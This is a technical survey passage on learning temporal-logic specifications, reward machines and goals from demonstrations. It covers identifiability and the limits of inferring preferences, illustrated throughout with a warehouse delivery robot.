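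The divergence is also positive when p is below q, so a specification and its negation would get the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, and exclude any specification with p below q.

Suppose nine of ten demonstrations satisfy a rule. The value of this evidence depends on how easy the rule is to satisfy by accident.

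| Chance of satisfying the rule at random | Divergence per demonstration | Likelihood of all ten, relative to random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 nats | 43 million |
| 0.5 | 0.37 nats | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, random actions satisfy the rule as often as the demonstrator does, so the demonstrations don't support it. The specification "true" also scores 0, because every trace satisfies it. This learner therefore doesn't favour "true" when all the demonstrations are successful, whereas a learner that looks for the smallest formula does.

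The score can distinguish the delivery rule from its faulty simplification without a negative trace. Suppose every shift has four steps, and a robot acting at random is equally likely to produce p, d or o at each step. Of the 81 possible traces, 41 satisfy the simplification, G(p → F d), and 34 satisfy the delivery rule. Ten demonstrations of pood satisfy both rules. If the rules were equally plausible beforehand, these demonstrations make the delivery rule (41/34)^10, or about 6.5, times as likely as the simplification. If the gripper locked after each pickup, a random robot would satisfy the two rules equally often, and the demonstrations wouldn't favour either rule.

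This preference for strict rules can go too far. A specification that accepts only pood has a chance rate of 1/81 and beats both others, so the result depends on which candidates the user allows.

Calculating the chance rate exactly is a hard counting problem, so the search avoids it where possible. If one candidate implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one scores at least as high, so the program can skip the looser one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this in a small grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. The robot started with rules to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn another from five demonstrations: after stepping in water, dry off before recharging. The program found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, after calculating the chance rate for only 172 of them.

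### Separating choices from luck

The chance-corrected score multiplies the probability of every violating trace by the same factor, whether the agent made a bad choice or had bad luck. It would treat the robot with the jammed gripper like one that never tried to deliver. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, explain that the underlying model lets an agent's predicted actions depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. This is harmless if each action has only one possible result, or if the agent never reacts to what happens. Otherwise, the learner needs a model of an agent that plans under uncertainty.

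They build one by working backwards from the end of the trace:

1. At the end, the value is λ if the trace satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't.
2. At each earlier step, the value Q of an action is the average value of the situations it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The value V of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all available actions.
4. The agent chooses each action with probability e^(Q − V).

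The number λ is the agent's *rationality coefficient*. At 0 the agent acts at random, and as λ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The learner adjusts λ until the modelled agent succeeds as often as the demonstrator did.

Suppose the robot is carrying an object with one step left in the shift. It can try to release the object, which works 90% of the time, or it can wait. If its goal is the delivery rule and λ is 3, trying has a value of 2.7 and waiting a value of 0, so the robot tries with probability 0.94. A robot acting at random tries with probability 0.5. The gripper jams 10% of the time in either case, so the jam cancels out when the learner compares them. A failed attempt is therefore 1.9 times as probable under the delivery rule as under random behaviour, which makes it evidence for the rule. The chance-corrected score, using the same success rates of 84% for the modelled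 robot and 45% for the random one, would multiply the probability of the failed attempt by 0.28 and count it as evidence against the rule.

Planning for a goal that depends on history takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the trace. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store the histories in a *binary decision diagram*, a compressed tree that merges branches with the same future and leaves out decisions that can no longer affect the result. The diagram grows only in proportion to the length of the trace.

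Another test used a different grid, where the agent slipped to the left in one move out of 32 and had ten steps to finish. It had to recharge, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it got wet. Of six unlabelled demonstrations, one failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time. The table compares the likelihood of all six under each candidate goal with their likelihood under random actions.

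| Candidate goal | Relative log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

The true goal beats the runner-up by 12 nats, a factor of about 160,000, despite the failed demonstration. "Avoid lava" does worse than random behaviour even though it is part of the true goal. This is probably because an agent whose only aim was to avoid lava would have kept further from it than the demonstrator did.

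In another test, the only evidence was a failed demonstration. Under the planning model, the true goal was more than three times as likely as the alternatives, while the older score ranked it last. But in both tests Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose the candidate goals themselves. They leave open how to find good candidates and how to set the prior.

### Turning surprises into labelled traces

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, searches for the goal among all DFAs. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) turned the problem into a series of ordinary DFA-learning problems in which the program makes up the labelled traces itself. It proceeds as follows:

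1. Sample a small DFA that fits the labels collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. Work out how an agent with this DFA as its goal would plan, and calculate the *surprise* of the demonstrations, which is minus the logarithm of their probability.
3. Choose a point in a demonstration where a change in the value of the alternatives would reduce the surprise. Sample a path that leaves the demonstration at that point.
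4. Give the path the opposite label to the one the DFA gives it, and add it to the collection.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose the robot has to move two objects and makes a separate trip for each, producing the trace pdpd. If its goal were G(p → F d), it could have carried both objects at once, so the second trip is surprising. DISS would conjecture that picking up both objects before delivering them is unacceptable, and label ppdd as a negative trace even though nobody recorded or judged it. Any DFA it learns next must reject ppdd.

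Some conjectures are wrong, so DISS must be able to withdraw them. It scores each DFA by adding its size to the surprise of the demonstrations, and lower scores are better. It always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that worsens it, though less often as the search goes on. Every ten rounds, it returns to one of the best results so far.

The experiments used two demonstrations in a grid like the earlier ones. In one, the agent went straight to a charging tile. In the other, wind pushed it into the water, and it detoured to a drying tile before heading for a charger. In the easier experiment, DISS received only an unfinished version of the second demonstration, along with the information that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava. It found a probable DFA in fewer than six rounds. In the harder experiment, it received both complete demonstrations and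 no prior knowledge, and the largest improvement came at round 15. Both DFAs included the drying rule, and the one from the harder experiment also treated lava as a dead end.

DISS found better DFAs than either a search in order of size or a version of itself that chose the points in step 3 at random. It took 353 seconds in the easier experiment and 542 in the harder one, compared with 820 and 617 for the search in order of size. Neither DFA matched the true task exactly, largely because the layout of the grid and a 15-step planning limit made some differences impossible to observe. The program also ignored plain tiles and treated repeated visits to one colour as a single visit, which made the task easier to learn. The results are encouraging, but two small experiments in one grid don't show how DISS would perform with more propositions or longer tasks.

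### Bayesian inference over templates

Planning models require a description of the environment, including the probability of each result of each action. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, do without one, and they also ignore the demonstrator's actions. Their learner considers only formulas that join conditions of three kinds with "and":

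- a proposition holds throughout, such as G safe;
- a subtask eventually gets done, such as F plate;
- one subtask comes before another, such as ¬bowl U plate.

The second and third kinds can also depend on circumstances, so that a bowl is required only if there is soup.

The prior includes each possible condition of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. For the order of subtasks, the user chooses one of three priors: a single sequence, several independent sequences, or a set of branching trees.

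Stricter formulas get a higher likelihood when the demonstrations satisfy them. If a formula joins n conditions, its likelihood is proportional to 2^n for each acceptable demonstration that satisfies it, and to a small constant for each one that doesn't. Shah and colleagues set the constant so that one violation cancels the evidence from four successes. This in effect assumes that random behaviour would meet each condition half the time, and so satisfy the whole formula with probability 1/2^n. The assumption avoids the hard counting problem but can be far from the truth. For example, adding the condition "the robot's power is on" raises the likelihood as much as adding one that is difficult to meet.

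Shah and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for acceptable demonstrations only, and the later version also uses unacceptable ones. In simulations where an agent visited several places and avoided threats, the likelihood function that rewards stricter formulas worked better than a plain one, which favoured simple, uninformative formulas. The best prior depended on the task. In one simulation, the prior for independent sequences led to the exact formula after enough demonstrations, but the prior for trees still hadn't after 30.

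Six people also set a dinner table while a motion-capture system tracked the objects, which gave 71 demonstrations. The true rules covered which pieces to place, the order of the plates and bowl, and a centrepiece to avoid. With the prior for independent sequences, the true specification was always among the five most probable. With the prior for trees, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon. The true rules did not require this order, but only four of the 71 demonstrations broke it.

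In a third test, an expert judged 24 simulated air-combat exercises against three objectives. The learned formulas predicted the expert's verdicts with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88, while neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. The networks had only learned to predict the more common verdict, so they were a weak baseline. The formulas also contained unnecessary conditions. For example, the formula for losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft required the attackers to release their weapons, because this often happened in successful exercises.

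None of the three kinds of condition can express the delivery rule, which applies again after every pickup. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) remove the templates in *ILCL*. They alternate between a genetic algorithm that searches for temporal-logic constraints and a reinforcement learner that maximises a task reward under those constraints. They also transfer the results to a real robot that inserts a peg into a shallow hole.

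### Learning the task and its costs together

An agent may care how it reaches its goal as well as whether it does. A robot that obeys the delivery rule might also avoid stairs. In *WFA-IRL*, Wang and Atanasov (2021) learn the task and these preferences separately.

A *weighted finite automaton* represents the task by giving each trace a numerical score instead of accepting or rejecting it. It has a starting vector α, a final vector β and a matrix W for each letter. The score of the trace pod is αᵀ W(p) W(o) W(d) β, and a trace counts as a success if its score reaches a chosen threshold. A DFA is a special case in which all the entries are 0 or 1. The learner builds a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, much like the observation table of L*, and fills it with the scores of the demonstrations. A standard matrix factorisation of this table then yields the automaton.

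A neural network represents the cost of each action. Wang and Atanasov model the expert as choosing an action with probability proportional to e^(−Q/η), where Q is the lowest total cost of completing the task after that action. When η is close to 0, the expert nearly always chooses an action with the lowest Q, and a larger η makes mistakes more likely. Training adjusts the costs to make the expert's recorded actions more probable.

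Wang and Atanasov tested the method on three simulated tasks, such as fetching a key to open a door. Each task had 32 expert demonstrations with a score of 1 and 128 failed traces from random exploration with a score of 0. The automaton therefore depends on these scores, and only the costs come from the expert's choices. On 64 new layouts, the method achieved average returns of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.73, almost the same as the expert's. Without the automaton, the returns fell to 0.68, 0.65 and 0.57.

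In one task, the automaton also learned an order of steps that the task didn't require. Every optimal demonstration moved a ball away from a door before picking up the key. In a new layout, picking up the key first was shorter, but the automaton didn't accept this order as a success, so the agent took the longer route.

### Mistakes in the recording

In the trace po, the robot might instead have delivered the object without the sensor detecting it. The method of Fahim and colleagues can handle this case because it allows for a few wrong truth values in each recording, and po differs from pd only in the truth value for delivery at the second step. The method still needs labelled demonstrations and does not take the demonstrator's choices into account.

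The partial successes in their air-conditioning tests may be due more to a hint than to this model of faulty sensors. The hint was a requirement that the formula mention both the cooling and whether the room was occupied. An older learner that assumes perfect recordings produced considerably better formulas when given the same requirement. In one of the four tests, it returned the same formula as the new method in 0.9 seconds instead of 27.

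### Recognising a goal from a known list

*Goal recognition* means working out which of several known goals an agent is currently pursuing. The usual methods compare the agent's actions with the best plans for each goal, so they need a model of the environment. Polyvyanyy, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Goal Recognition Using Off-The-Shelf Process Mining Techniques*, use past traces instead. For each goal, they mine a *Petri net*, a kind of flowchart, from traces of agents that pursued it. They then align the new trace with each net, matching as many steps as possible, and add up penalties for the unmatched steps, giving more weight to recent ones.

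A goal with penalty ω has probability proportional to e^(−βω), where β = 1/(1 + the smallest penalty of any goal). When the trace fits none of the nets well, β is small and the probabilities are nearly equal.

In one example, an agent takes an indirect walk across a grid to goal E, one of six possible goals. Of its first five moves, the fourth and fifth don't match the net for goal A. Each mismatch counts as 1, which the method multiplies by the number of the move. It then doubles the total for each unmatched move at the end, giving a penalty of (4 + 5) × 2², or 36. The penalty for E is about 106. If A and E were the only candidates, A would have a probability of 87% at this point. E became the most probable of the six goals only towards the end of the walk.

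The method worked well in grids with three goals, even when the test agents took longer detours than the training agents. In a block-stacking puzzle, it was faster than two planning-based methods but needed more of the trace. After 10% of the actions, its list of likely goals included the right one 45% of the time, compared with 84% and 89% for the other two. After all the actions, its list included the right goal 99% of the time.

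Polyvyanyy and colleagues also tested the method on real logs of building permits from five Dutch municipalities. With 80% of the traces used for training, precision was 0.74 and recall 0.77 on complete traces. But the "goal" in this test was the municipality that had handled the application, and all five municipalities had much the same aim. The result therefore measures how well the method recognises an organisation's way of working rather than its goal.

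### What each method assumes about the demonstrator

The demonstration with the jammed gripper shows the differences. The last column of the table shows how that one demonstration affects a rule that requires a delivery after a pickup.

| Method | Assumption about the demonstrator | Effect of the failed delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected score | succeeds at least as often as random actions would | counts against the rule |
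| Maximum causal entropy, DISS | plans ahead, knows the odds and prefers better actions | can support the rule, because the robot tried |
| Bayesian templates | usually satisfies the goal in demonstrations labelled acceptable | counts against the rule if labelled acceptable |
| Weighted automaton with costs | succeeds, usually by a cheap route | helps to define failure if scored 0 |
| Uncertain recordings | none about choices; the recording may contain a few errors | fits the rule as a missed delivery if labelled acceptable |
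| Process mining | acts like earlier agents with the same goal | counts as a mismatch if those agents delivered |

The planning models learn the most from a few demonstrations, but they assume that the agent understands its environment. Suppose the robot makes two trips only because its software wrongly reports that the gripper can't hold two objects. DISS would still infer that carrying both is unacceptable, because its planner includes an option that the robot's software ruled out. The grid experiments don't test for such mistakes. To allow for them, the learner would have to infer the agent's beliefs as well as its goal, and a different belief can often explain the same trace just as well as a different goal can.

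## When several goals explain the same behaviour

If the warehouse robot's gripper stays locked between the shelf and the drop-off point, the robot can carry only one object at a time, so it never makes two pickups without a delivery between them. Response(pickup, delivery) and AlternateResponse(pickup, delivery) differ only on traces with two such pickups, so they classify every trace this robot can produce in the same way. Observing more shifts wouldn't help to choose between them, and neither would correct labels or a perfect model of how the robot plans.

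The difference appears when the warehouse buys a robot that can carry two objects. Under Response, the robot can collect both and deliver them in one trip, but under AlternateResponse it has to make two trips. If the objects scratch each other, the manager may have wanted to prevent the single trip.

A goal is *identifiable* if the available data determine it, apart from differences that cannot matter in the given setting. The difference between these two rules cannot matter for the old robot but can for the new one, so the old robot's traces identify the goal well enough only for the old robot.

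### Traces that never appear

A log can also lack a trace that the robot could easily have produced. Suppose the drop-off point is one step from the shelf and the robot always delivers at once to save time. Its log contains pd, pdpd and so on, which fits both "deliver at the next step" (ChainResponse) and "deliver eventually" (Response). The robot could also produce pod, but has no reason to under either goal, because it is saving time. An obstacle on the direct route would show which goal the robot has, because a robot with the Response goal would take the detour, while one with the ChainResponse goal could satisfy it only by leaving the object on the shelf.

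Habits are harder to deal with. Suppose the robot waits one step after every pickup because of a setting left over from an older gripper, so its log contains pod and podpod. A learner that assumes efficient planning will infer that the wait has a purpose, such as letting the load settle, while one that allows for pointless habits may infer that it has none. Moving the robot to another warehouse wouldn't show which is right, because it would wait there too.

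### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the founding work on the subject, describes the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear program can find quickly. This avoids the zero reward, but a wide margin isn't evidence that the agent has that reward.

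Some of the ambiguity is only in how the reward is spread over the steps. The delivery robot's reward machine gives 1 for each delivery. A second machine gives 0.45 for a pickup, subtracts 0.05 for each further step of carrying, gives 0.5 on delivery and subtracts 0.5 for a forbidden second pickup. With a discount factor of 0.9, counted from the pickup, a delivery two steps later is worth 0.9² = 0.81 under the first machine and 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81 under the second. The discounted totals agree for every run that never ends, so no behaviour in any warehouse could distinguish the two machines. Nobody needs to distinguish them, although a person reading the second might think that the robot likes picking things up for its own sake.

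The ambiguity about carrying capacity does matter in other environments, so observing the agent there may help resolve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved that this can work for an agent that values some randomness in its choices as well as reward. An observer can infer from the probabilities of such an agent's actions how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. Observing the agent with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Two warehouses with quite different layouts may still not be different enough, because if the gripper locks in both, the agent will never make a second pickup in either.

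### Goals and biases

All of these results assume that the agent pursues its goal well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's rationality as well as its faults, such as impatience and forgetfulness. The learner knows the policy π and has to find a pair with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function belongs to such a pair, since p can be the planner that returns π for every reward.

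Each of these explanations fits the delivery robot's behaviour perfectly:

- The robot wants to make deliveries and plans well.
- The robot wants to avoid deliveries and always chooses the worst action for its own goal.
- The robot wants nothing, and its planner just happens to produce these movements.
- At each moment the robot wants to make precisely the movement it makes, and it never looks ahead.

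A robot that wants to avoid deliveries but always acts against its own goal will behave exactly like a sensible delivery robot in every warehouse, so observing it in more environments can't rule out the possibility that it wants to avoid them. But if someone copied that supposed goal into a competent new robot, the new robot would keep everything away from the drop-off point.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the sensible one. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any fitting pair yields the policy after one short extra step, applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in which the robot wants nothing or wants its own movements need programs barely longer than the policy's, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The perverse pair needs only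 two more minus signs than the sensible one. These results hold in any programming language that can express such steps briefly, and counting running time as well as length doesn't change them.

They also argue, without proof, that a sensible account of a real person is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to include the exact strength of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds when they hear the arguments.

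Not knowing an agent's beliefs can make its goal as hard to infer as not knowing its biases. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and she calls when Bob bets as if his were stronger. She may want Bob's money and think, judging from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, judging from his confidence, that she will probably lose. Calling is sensible in either case, though the goals are opposites. Someone who could inspect how she reached her decision might be able to tell which goal she has, if they knew what each part of the process represented.

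The theorem applies to learners that assume nothing about the planner, so it doesn't show that goals are unknowable. People often agree about what somebody else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions that observation alone can't provide. The planning models used to infer specifications from demonstrations include one, that the agent takes better actions more often. The people who wrote a robot's planning software may be able to specify its planner, but nobody can do this for a person.

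### How little a learner can assume

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for weaker assumptions that would still work. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that attributes the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

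They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner instead of choosing a bias in advance, and assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. This alone doesn't exclude the perverse explanation, so they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the learner knows the rewards in some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards in the other tasks from the behaviour seen there. The second is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner then knows no rewards, and keeps the planner near an optimal one while fitting both the planner and the rewards.

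The simulated demonstrators moved around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to small rewards nearby, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Learning the planner led to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from capturing the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality was still the better choice, though Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve as neural planners did.

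It is realistic to assume that some of the rewards are known in the warehouse. To find out whether the robot waits after each pickup out of habit, the staff could give it a load that can't shift and tell it to hurry. If it still waits, the load probably isn't the reason.

### Choosing when the ambiguity remains

Sometimes no further evidence is available and someone has to act anyway. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the *feasible set*, the set of all rewards that fit the evidence, and proceed as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend looking at the whole set. If L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, they choose the x that minimises

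max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

Suppose the new robot has room for two objects, and that an unnecessary second trip counts as a loss of 1 and a scratched object as a loss of 10. The robust choice is to go twice, because the loss is then at most 1, which occurs if the rule was only Response, whereas carrying both objects together may lead to a loss of 10.

Lazzati and Metelli define the *uninformativeness* of the evidence as the worst loss that remains after the best choice. It depends on what the evidence is used for. In this example, the old robot's log has an uninformativeness of 1 for instructing the new robot, but 0 for instructing the old one, which will behave acceptably under either rule.

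The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m that any feasible reward allows, then returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. In a small simulation, a traveller on a three-lane road valued a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had only one demonstration and five comparisons as evidence of these values. For this traveller, always steering right was better than always steering left by 0.39. The feasible rewards allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned 0.20, with a possible error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64. The range is more useful here than the estimate because it includes zero, which shows that the evidence wasn't enough to tell which policy the traveller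 preferred.

Worst-case reasoning is useful only if the set of feasible rewards is limited. Lazzati and Metelli limit it by assuming, for instance, that the demonstrator comes within a known margin of the best possible result. With no assumption about the planner, every reward is feasible, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any policy then falls short under some reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

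### Reward machines from an optimal policy

If the learner does assume that the agent is optimal, we can say exactly what behaviour reveals about a goal with memory. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) consider a learner that observes the environment's states, each state's letter and the agent's actions. It sees neither the rewards nor the current state of the agent's reward machine. They call a reward machine's state a *node* to distinguish it from the environment's states.

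The learner's evidence is a *prefix tree policy*, π(a | s, σ), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s after the sequence of letters σ. The agent chooses its action based only on s and its current node, so σ affects the choice only by determining that node. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different prefixes, the prefixes must lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of prefixes a *negative example*.

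Suppose the state in the delivery robot example doesn't show whether the robot is holding anything. In the aisle after the prefix o, the robot heads for the shelf. In the same place after opo, it heads for the drop-off point. After oppo, it has permanently broken the rule and has nothing left to gain, so it moves at random. Any two of these prefixes form a negative example, so the machine needs at least three nodes. A difference in the robot's behaviour shows that two prefixes lead to different nodes, as a distinguishing continuation does in L\*. Identical behaviour doesn't show that they lead to the same node, because the robot may take the same action in two different nodes.

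A SAT solver then searches for the smallest machine, much as in Heule and Verwer's method for DFAs. The constraints require the two prefixes in each negative example to end at different nodes, instead of keeping accepting and rejecting states apart. Once the transitions are fixed, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method infers the rewards.

Users can add a constraint that repeating a letter never changes the node, which suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long each stage lasts. In one test, this cut the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264. But the constraint would make the delivery rule impossible to learn, because a second p in a row has to lead from carrying to failed.

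Prefixes can be arbitrarily long, so the learner needs a length at which it can stop. Shehab and colleagues prove that prefixes of up to |S| × u² letters are sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. If the true machine and a learned one run side by side, the environment state and the two machines' current nodes have at most |S| × u² combinations, so a longer run must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter run that ends in the same place, so prefixes beyond the limit add no information.

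The learned machine is guaranteed to be *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning that the two produce the same prefix tree policy in the environment observed. This guarantee can be weak. If the gripper locks, any model of the environment has to include the lock, because it affects what the robot can do next. The state then shows whether the robot is carrying something, so the robot's choices depend only on the current state and there are no negative examples. The smallest machine has a single node and rewards every delivery. It fully explains the robot's behaviour in this warehouse but omits the rule against a second pickup.

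### What the experiments recovered

When Shehab and colleagues gave their program the exact policy, it needed much shorter prefixes than the theorem requires.

| Task | Environment states | Prefix length guaranteed to suffice | Prefix length used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 256 | 6 | true machine |
| The same, with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | true machine |
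| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | true machine |
| Stack blocks, avoiding a bad arrangement | 60 | 540 | 8 | smaller machine |

In the last task, the true machine has four nodes. One represents success, after which the agent is rewarded forever whatever it does, and another represents failure, after which it is never rewarded again. The agent has no reason to prefer any action at either node, so it acts at random at both, and the learned machine merges them. A user who looked only at the nodes could not tell whether the task had succeeded or failed. When the program could use four nodes, it found more than a thousand machines that fitted the same evidence.

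Recorded demonstrations give only estimates of the agent's probabilities. The program therefore accepts a negative example only if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a MaxSAT solver satisfies as many of the examples as it can. For the three block arrangements, 5,000 simulated demonstrations left two possible machines, and a million left only the true one. Shehab and colleagues also used a million runs of a simulated robot arm that touched three targets in order. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were false, enough that no machine satisfied them all. MaxSAT narrowed the possibilities to two machines. The same two remained after the researchers used the true machine to remove the false examples, so the demonstrations did not contain enough information to decide between them.

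The program also learned from 200 recorded paths of thirsty mice in a maze. With two nodes allowed, it found a single machine, in which a mouse first looks for water and then explores or goes home. This agrees with what other researchers have reported about these mice, but the fit is poor. The distance between the policy predicted by the learned rewards and the mice's actual policy was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for choosing every action at random. Real mice may not be optimal in the sense the method requires.

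### Asking what the expert would do

All these experiments required someone to assign a letter to each state beforehand. In April 2026, Shehab and colleagues removed this requirement in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. The learner observes only the states the agent passes through and how it acts afterwards. Extra variables in the SAT problem assign a letter to each state, so the solver finds the letters and the machine together. The bound on the length of the history stays the same.

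The amount of data becomes a serious obstacle, however. In a grid of 16 cells, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million negative examples, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Most of them were redundant, so the active version of the method starts with short histories and asks about a few well-chosen longer ones:

1. Solve the SAT problem for the short histories and take a sample of the machines that fit.
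2. For each machine in the sample, search at random for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same environment state and that this machine sends to the same node.
3. Count how many sampled machines send the two histories to the same node and how many send them to different nodes. The best pairs divide the sample in half.
4. Find out how the expert would act after each history in the 250 best pairs. If it would act differently, add the pair as a negative example, which eliminates every machine that sends both histories to the same node.
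5. Solve the SAT problem again and repeat with longer histories, until the remaining machines differ only in the names of their nodes and letters.

An ideal pair lets the learner eliminate half of the sample if the expert acts differently after the two histories, but nothing if the expert acts the same. By contrast, Roy and Huang's distinguishing queries rule out a formula whatever the answer.

In one test, the expert had to travel back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. Histories of three steps left more than 150,000 possible machines. With samples of 100 machines, the active learner found the right machine and the right grouping of cells in all 15 trials once histories reached 12 steps. Random queries had not narrowed the candidates usefully even at 20 steps. In the task of patrolling four rooms, the active learner succeeded in 29 of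 30 trials by step 13 with samples of 200, while random queries left an average of 378 candidates. The active learner needed about 290,000 negative examples instead of 414 million, and took about one hour instead of two.

Both environments had only 16 cells, and the learner could obtain the expert's exact action probabilities after any history it chose. A person could hardly supply these probabilities, and an animal couldn't. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating them from recorded behaviour, as in the earlier work, but they haven't yet combined this estimation with the active method.

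Its queries are also limited to histories that can occur in the environment, so in the warehouse with the locking gripper they would never reveal the rule against a second pickup. We can ask the manager about other histories too. A program that compares the automata for Response and AlternateResponse will find ppd immediately, and the manager can say whether that history would be acceptable even without a robot that could produce it.

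## Turning raw recordings into events

The manager can answer a question about ppd only because somebody had decided to record pickups and deliveries. The robot produces camera images, joint angles and motor currents, and an office system produces database entries. Most methods start after someone has turned these recordings into propositions or activity names, and a poor choice of propositions or names can prevent any learner from finding the right rule.

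### Distinctions that the letters leave out

Suppose the robot may carry several books together but must deliver each vase before picking up anything else. Its log uses only the letters p, d and o. Collecting two books and then delivering them together produces the trace ppd, and so does doing the same with two vases. Only the first behaviour is acceptable, but any automaton or formula over these letters must either accept both or reject both.

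A learner that must fit every label will find no solution, which at least alerts the user. One that tolerates mistakes will treat the rarer label as an error. If most double pickups involve books, it may return Response(pickup, delivery), which lets the robot carry more than one vase at a time. A Declare miner would find the same rule in the unlabelled log, with no sign that anything was missing. Adding a proposition f, true when the robot picks up something fragile, solves the problem because the rule then becomes G((p ∧ f) → X(¬p U d)).

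Recording everything just in case can mislead the learner, because irrelevant propositions can fit the labels by chance. Suppose the log includes twenty irrelevant propositions, such as whether a lamp is on, and each is true at the start of a shift with probability ½. In the sample with pd, d and pod as positive traces and p and ppd as negative, a given proposition has a 1/32 chance of being true at the start of all three positive traces and neither negative trace. The chance that at least one of the twenty fits the labels this way is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%. That proposition would be a formula of size 1, so a learner that minimises formula size would choose it.

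*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed vocabulary but is designed to expose its gaps. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, identifies the events in a video of somebody doing a task. It may describe them only with predicates from a short list, such as Near, Grasped, Released and Static. If the list lacks an important concept, the model has to report it as missing instead of inventing a predicate. "Fragile" isn't on the list, so a video of someone handling vases should lead to such a report, provided the model recognises that fragility matters.

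The model then turns the events into formulas of signal temporal logic with the numbers left blank, and a program fills in the numbers from successful robot runs. For example, it can set the maximum distance that counts as Near to the 95th percentile of the distances in those runs. This step can spoil a sensible formula. In one test, a robot had to stand a peg upright and let go of it. The program counted a tilt of up to 15.9 degrees as upright, but the peg falls over beyond 11.8 degrees. The robot got the peg upright at some point in 59% of episodes, but the peg was still upright at the end in only 5%. Averaged over four tasks, however, the robots ended in success 67% of the time, compared with 60% for the benchmark's hand-written rewards.

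### Learning the symbols along with the task

Zhan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *LATMOS*, do without a list of symbols. They train neural networks on recordings of successful runs, using three components:

1. An *encoder* turns each observation, such as an image or a segment of video, into a list of numbers. It combines the output of a large pre-trained network, which stays fixed, with that of a small network trained for the task. Similar scenes get similar numbers, which serve as letters.
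2. A *sequence model* updates another list of numbers after each observation, much as a DFA moves from state to state.
3. A *decoder* turns this state into the probability that the run has been correct so far.

Training also requires failures, which the program generates from the demonstrations. For every step of every demonstration, it copies the demonstration up to that step and fills the rest with random observations. It labels the copied steps 1 and the random steps 0, and the networks learn to predict these labels.

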